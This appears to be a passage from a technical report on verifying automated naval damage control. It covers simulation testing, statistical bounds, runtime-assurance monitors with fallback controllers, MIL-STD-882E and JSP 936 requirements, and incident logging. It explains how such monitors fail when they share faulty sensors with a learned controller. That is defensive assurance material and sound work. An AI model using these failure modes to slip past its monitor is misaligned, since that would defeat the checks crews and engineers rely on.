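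Their own prototype gave each simulated sailor a skill level, protective clothing and a limit on working time. Sailors could be injured, and messages could go missing. But the prototype left out supervisory control systems, so it could not show whether automation helped. *Battle Damage Recovery* (DeVogel, 2024) reports later US Navy work. In 2023 two naval centres modelled damage to a destroyer, including the loss of equipment and people, and in 2024 one of them demonstrated prototype hardware that restored part of the ship's combat capability. The slides don't show how reliable the hardware was, because they give no test conditions or failure rates.

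Engineers can connect the real controller to a simulated ship and deliberately feed it faulty data. *Software Safety Functionality Hazard Assessment* (Whitford, 2015) lists four problems to look for: late data, corrupted or lost data, wrong values, and sets of values that do not belong together. The last is easy to miss because each value can be accurate. Suppose one of two 4 MW generators trips and load shedding cuts demand to 3 MW. A controller that combines the new demand with the old supply calculates 8 − 3 = 5 MW to spare, when the ship has only 1 MW. Engineers can produce this error in a test by delaying one message by half a second.

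Full-scale test fires reveal problems that nobody planned, such as the electromagnetic interference in the 2001 DC-ARM trials. The team also added sensor damage deliberately, but that damage was unvalidated guesswork. In a shock trial, a navy sets off a large charge in the water near a crewed ship. Engineers can leave the damage control software running to see whether a loose connector or a bouncing relay contact triggers a false action, but they cannot breach the hull to see how the software responds.

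When a system runs at sea without authority to act, it receives live data and logs what it would have done, while the crew make the decisions. This is a good way to find out how often cooking, welding and routine pump changes would trigger a false action. The system may be right when it disagrees with the crew, so somebody has to judge each disagreement afterwards using better information than either had at the time. Agreement is also weak evidence if both relied on the same faulty gauge. The comparison becomes less reliable after the first disagreement, because if the crew close a valve that the system would have left open, every later reading reflects the crew's choice.

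### What 300 clean simulations prove

Suppose a controller goes through 300 independent simulated hits without one false isolation. If its true rate of false isolation is *p* per hit, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 per cent.

A higher rate would have produced at least one false isolation more than 95 per cent of the time. For large numbers of tests, 3 divided by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer.

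| Tests without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row matches the wartime tests of 2001, in which the supervisory system marked the wrecked compartments correctly all four times. Four successes are encouraging but cannot rule out a system that fails half the time. One false isolation in 300 hits would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6 per cent.

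The bound holds only if the hits are independent. If engineers simulate 10 impact points 30 times each, changing only the random noise, and the impact point largely determines the result, they have closer to 10 independent tests than 300. Ten tests without a failure give a bound of 26 per cent.

The error bound also applies only to hits like those in the simulation. Suppose the model represents 90 per cent of real hits well, with an error rate of at most 1 per cent, and the other 10 per cent badly. The error rate for the badly represented hits could be as high as 100 per cent, so the overall bound is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100, or about 11 per cent. Running another 10,000 simulations would barely lower it, but a better model of sensor damage might.

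Engineers can also undermine the result by reusing the same hits after a repair. If hit 180 causes a false isolation and they rerun the same 300 hits after repairing the program, a clean result shows mainly that the repair worked on those hits. They need a fresh set to support the 1 per cent claim. They must also count missed breaks, because a controller that never closes a valve would pass a test that counts only false isolations.

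### A monitor and a fallback controller

Since tests cannot cover every hit, engineers can also check the controller's decisions while it runs. This is called runtime assurance. A complex controller, perhaps a learned one, proposes actions, and a much simpler monitor decides whether to let each one through. The steps are:

1. The controller proposes an action, such as connecting the radar.
2. The monitor predicts the state of the ship after the action.
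3. It compares that state with a safe set, for example "load below the generators' limit, at least one fire pump running, no current in a cable that failed its test".
4. It also checks that the fallback controller could still recover if the next step went wrong.
5. If both checks pass, the action goes ahead.
6. If either fails, the monitor blocks the action and hands control to the fallback controller, a simple, verified program that might only shed load from a fixed list.
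7. The complex controller gets control back after a set period of normal readings, or when an officer allows it.

Su and colleagues point out that it is easy to keep a power controller's commands within their limits but difficult to guarantee that they leave the network in a safe state, because networks respond in complicated ways.

The fourth step determines how early the monitor must intervene. The 5 MVA generator from the earlier example trips at 57 Hz, and a 1 MW overload lowers its frequency by 3 Hz per second. If the fallback controller needs 0.2 seconds to shed the excess, the frequency falls another 0.6 Hz, so the monitor must hand over control at 57.6 Hz or above. For a 2 MW overload, it must do so at 58.2 Hz or above.

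This protection can fail if the monitor uses the same damaged sensors as the controller. Suppose a hydrant's sensor is stuck at "closed", so the controller classifies the flow to a hose as a leak. The monitor reads the same sensor and approves closing the valve.

Suppose, for illustration, that the controller proposes an unsafe closure in 2 per cent of incidents, and a monitor with its own sensors misses 5 per cent of those proposals. Unsafe closures then happen in 0.1 per cent of incidents. If half of the unsafe proposals come from a sensor that also misleads the monitor, the monitor misses all of that half, and the figure becomes 1% + (1% × 5%), or 1.05 per cent, about ten times as high.

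The monitor therefore needs at least one measurement of its own, preferably of the physical effect. A generator's frequency falls when it is overloaded, regardless of what the database contains. A pressure gauge on the hose side of the valve, with its own cable, provides a similar check on the water supply. The fallback controller needs the same independence, because otherwise it would take over using the same bad data.

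After a severe hit, the safe set may also be empty. If only 0.4 MW remains and the smallest fire pump needs 0.5 MW, no action can satisfy both "at least one pump running" and "no overload". Designers have to decide beforehand which limit the system may break.

### How MIL-STD-882E sets the amount of testing

The American standard bases the amount of work required on how severe the accident could be and how much control the software has. Smith (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, sets out the five control categories, and Whitford gives the matrix that combines them with severity. The numbers in the table are the criticality index, where 1 requires the most work. "Catastrophic" includes any death or a loss of at least $10 million.

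| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: acts with no chance for anyone or anything to step in safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: leaves time for an independent safeguard, or displays a warning that needs immediate action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault tolerant: something else must complete the command, with independent backups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
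| Influential: informs decisions, but nobody has to act on it to prevent an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The categories do not match the authority levels one for one. Load shedding at "act and report" is probably autonomous, because nobody can intervene in a third of a second. But a system that only recommends may still be semi-autonomous. If its display is the crew's only warning that a magazine is heating up, a missing alarm could be as deadly as a wrong command, so the software needs index 1 treatment.

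Index 4 software needs safety testing. Index 3 software needs deeper testing and an analysis of its requirements and architecture. At index 2 the analysis must also cover the design, and at index 1 it must cover the design and the code.

Tests alone are not enough, as one of Whitford's examples from a weapon shows. A command blocks the weapon for 20 seconds, but if a new command arrives just as the old timer runs out, the old timer can cancel the new block. A fire main valve could have the same flaw. If a hose team renewed its hold on the valve just as the old timer expired, the timer could clear the renewed hold and the valve would close. Suppose this happens only when the renewal falls within a particular millisecond of the final second. A test that renews the hold at a random time in that second has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw, and 300 such tests would miss it 74 per cent of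 the time. Somebody reading the code can find it in an afternoon. The fix is to label each hold so that a timer can cancel only its own.

Reading the code helps much less with a neural network, because its behaviour depends on numbers set during training. If a team cannot complete the index 1 tasks, the standard requires the programme manager to prepare a formal assessment so that someone can accept a "high" risk. If the index 2 tasks are incomplete, the risk is "serious". The users' representative must formally agree in either case. The standard would therefore let a navy put a learned policy in charge of dangerous equipment, but only if a named authority accepted the risk in writing.

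An independent monitor can reduce the burden. If engineers can show that it qualifies the learned policy as redundant fault tolerant, the index for a catastrophic accident changes from 1 to 2, a less demanding level. The most demanding work then shifts to the monitor, which is small enough for engineers to read. The reduction should not apply if the monitor shares the policy's sensors.

Whitford found that programmes often stopped at labelling requirements as "safety" and testing those, which is at best index 3 work. *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities, 2018) covers the tasks in detail.

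The current edition appears to be the US Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), which a standards catalogue still listed as active in June 2026. AcqNotes, an unofficial guide to US defence procurement, says programmes must assess hazards from AI and autonomy as part of system safety. The standard may change soon. A 2024 presentation published by NDIA, an American defence industry association, reported 62 gaps in it and described plans for a new edition, 882F, which would need approval from the responsible bodies.

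### What the UK requires of military AI

The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is a directive for the ministry's staff and, through contracts, its suppliers. It separates compulsory steps ("must") from good practice ("should"). The steps below matter most for damage control.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Analyse the hazards that AI introduces, including bad training data | Must |
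| Keep training, test and verification data separate | Must |
| Test across the intended operating conditions, including their edges | Must |
| Demonstrate safe behaviour outside those conditions | Must |
| Retest old and new behaviour after an update | Must |
| Monitor performance and operating conditions in service | Must |
| Collect verification data separately from training data, where possible | Should |
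| Have an expert check the output when it supports a risky decision | Should |
| Record why AI is better than existing technology, for major risks | Should |

Damage tests would still be needed even if a supplier defined the intended conditions as an undamaged ship, because the third and fourth "musts" together cover conditions both within and outside that definition. For load shedding, the expert check has to happen beforehand, when somebody approves the list.

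Under JSP 936, a team can also argue that the AI carries no more risk than the people or equipment it replaces. If crews wrongly isolated a healthy pipe in 5 per cent of hits, 59 tests without that error would be enough to support the argument, at least for hits like those tested. But the crews' actual error rate is hard to establish. Hoover and colleagues wrote in 2009 that no accepted, objective method existed for comparing damage control teams.

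Whether the directive covers fixed logic is a matter of judgement. It describes AI broadly enough to include expert systems, which follow written rules, but it distinguishes autonomous systems from automated ones that only carry out programmed actions. It probably doesn't cover a valve that closes at a set pressure, but it clearly covers a reinforcement learning policy. The directive also rules out AI where enough evidence is so hard to gather that the risk is too great.

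Not every project meets these requirements yet. The cover note calls the directive an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists version 1.1 as in force. The ministry requires a review at least every two years, so the next is due by November 2026. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* argues that the duty to monitor performance "at an appropriate rate" has not yet been turned into concrete contract terms. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) also examines practical difficulties in applying the directive.

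### Rules for naval ships, weapons and merchant ships

Classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register and DNV, write technical rules for ships and inspect ships for compliance. Several publish separate rules for naval vessels, which become binding when a navy adopts them or writes them into a contract. Such rules typically cover alarms, backup power, local control and how equipment should fail. A certificate is useful evidence that a valve controller tolerates vibration and heat, but it does not show that the controller will choose the right valve after a missile hit, so the navy has to specify a test for that itself.

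The January 2023 edition of the US directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, covers weapons that can select and engage targets, so it does not apply to a program that closes valves or sheds load. If the program restores power to a gun that fires automatically, the directive still covers the gun, and engineers should check that the gun does not restart in a different firing mode after the power cut.

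The International Maritime Organization's code for autonomous ships is aimed at merchant cargo vessels, and the main treaty on safety at sea, SOLAS, exempts warships. The organisation planned a voluntary version for 2026 and a mandatory one later. Navies developing uncrewed ships may find parts of the code useful, but it would not bind their warships.

### What the system should record

After an incident, investigators need to know whether the system had bad data, reached the wrong conclusion or chose the wrong action. JSP 936 requires auditable evidence of how an organisation manages AI, and MIL-STD-882E requires a log of known hazards. Neither prescribes a record of each action in an emergency, so the record below is a proposal, filled in for an imaginary false isolation.

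| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Raw inputs | 1,100 litres a minute entering the section, 200 leaving; both hydrant sensors read "closed" |
| Inferred state | Broken pipe between valves 12 and 14, probability 0.93 |
| Alternatives rejected | Ask the crew first; close valve 12 only |
| Action | Closed valves 12 and 14 at 14:03:22 |
| Authority level | Act and report, because the loss exceeded 800 litres a minute |
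| Software version | Controller 4.2, pipe map of 3 March, priority set to saving the ship |
| Operator response | Officer reopened both valves at 14:04:10 |
| Outcome | No break found; two hose teams had opened hydrants with failed sensors |

Each field lets auditors rule out a different explanation. They need the raw inputs to tell that the sensors had failed, and the rejected alternatives to tell whether the program had considered asking the crew. A person who inspected the pipe has to supply the outcome, because the controller's readings cannot confirm it.

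The system should also log commands at the button or lever where the crew give them. A small recorder beside Helge Ingstad's emergency stop could have shown whether the signal was lost on the way to the central log.

Storage is not much of an obstacle. If 5,000 sensors each produce ten 8-byte readings a second, an hour of data takes about 1.4 gigabytes, and a day about 35.

### Keeping and replaying the log

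A fire that destroys the damage control computer could also destroy the log stored on it. Engineers could keep copies in at least two fire zones, each with a battery, and have every smart valve and breaker store a record of its own last few hours in case the network splits. A recorder that floats free, like those on merchant ships, would help if the ship sinks, but the navy would have to encrypt its data because it would detail the ship's weaknesses.

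The systems that keep copies of the log need matching clocks. If one clock is five seconds slow, a valve may appear to have closed before the pressure dropped. Numbering the messages as well as timestamping them helps investigators recover their order. To expose tampering, each entry can include a code calculated from the previous entry. If someone changes or deletes an entry, the code in the next one will no longer match.

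With a complete log, engineers can replay the incident by feeding the recorded inputs into the same software version, which should make the same decisions. For a random search like that of Xu and colleagues, the log must also include the starting number of the random sequence.

Engineers can also use replay to test changes. For example, they can remove the failed hydrant sensors and see whether the controller still closes the valves. But once the new decision differs from the old one, the rest of the log no longer applies, because it contains the pressures that followed closing the valves. From that point on, engineers need a simulation again to estimate what would have happened with the valves open.

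### Changing the software and the priorities

An update can fix one fault and create another, so JSP 936 requires tests of both existing and new behaviour. It also asks for a fresh demonstration after a substantial change to the host system, such as a new processor or operating system. Changes to the ship matter too, because a program that hasn't been updated will have the wrong map after a dockyard moves a pipe.

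Statistical evidence from one software version does not automatically apply to the next. Even if version 4.2 handled 300 hits without error, the count for version 4.3 starts again at zero unless engineers can show that the change could not affect isolation. Engineers can easily rerun simulations, but replacing a year of evidence from sea takes another year, which is a good reason to update the decision software rarely and in large, well-tested steps.

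A cautious sequence, again a proposal, would test each new version on old logs, then in simulation, then on the real controller, and then on one ship without authority to act. The ship would keep the previous version ready to reload, accept only updates with a valid digital signature, and never install one during an emergency. A learned policy would not train at sea, because the version in use would then no longer be the one that passed the tests.

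The directive also requires operators to take an AI system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds. They can do this on a lightly crewed warship only if the fixed rules and manual controls still work without the AI, so the tests before service should include a fire with the AI switched off.

Priorities need their own controls because a changed weight can alter the plan as much as changed code. The following division is a proposal.

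| Change | Who may make it |
|---|---|
| Choose among tested priority settings | Captain, at any time |
| Lower an action's authority level | Damage control officer, at any time |
| Raise an action's authority level | Captain, within limits approved ashore |
| Alter the monitor's safe set | Engineering authority ashore, after new tests |
| Install software or a retrained model | Engineering authority ashore, after new tests |

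The captain chooses among tested settings because free choice would create too many combinations to test. Giving each of five loads a weight from 1 to 10 allows 100,000 combinations. At 5 seconds each, a solver would need almost six days to test them all for a single pattern of damage. Half a dozen settings, such as "expecting another missile" or "drifting towards shore", are few enough to test against thousands of hits. If a navy lets the captain type in a weight, the program should reject any value it cannot process.
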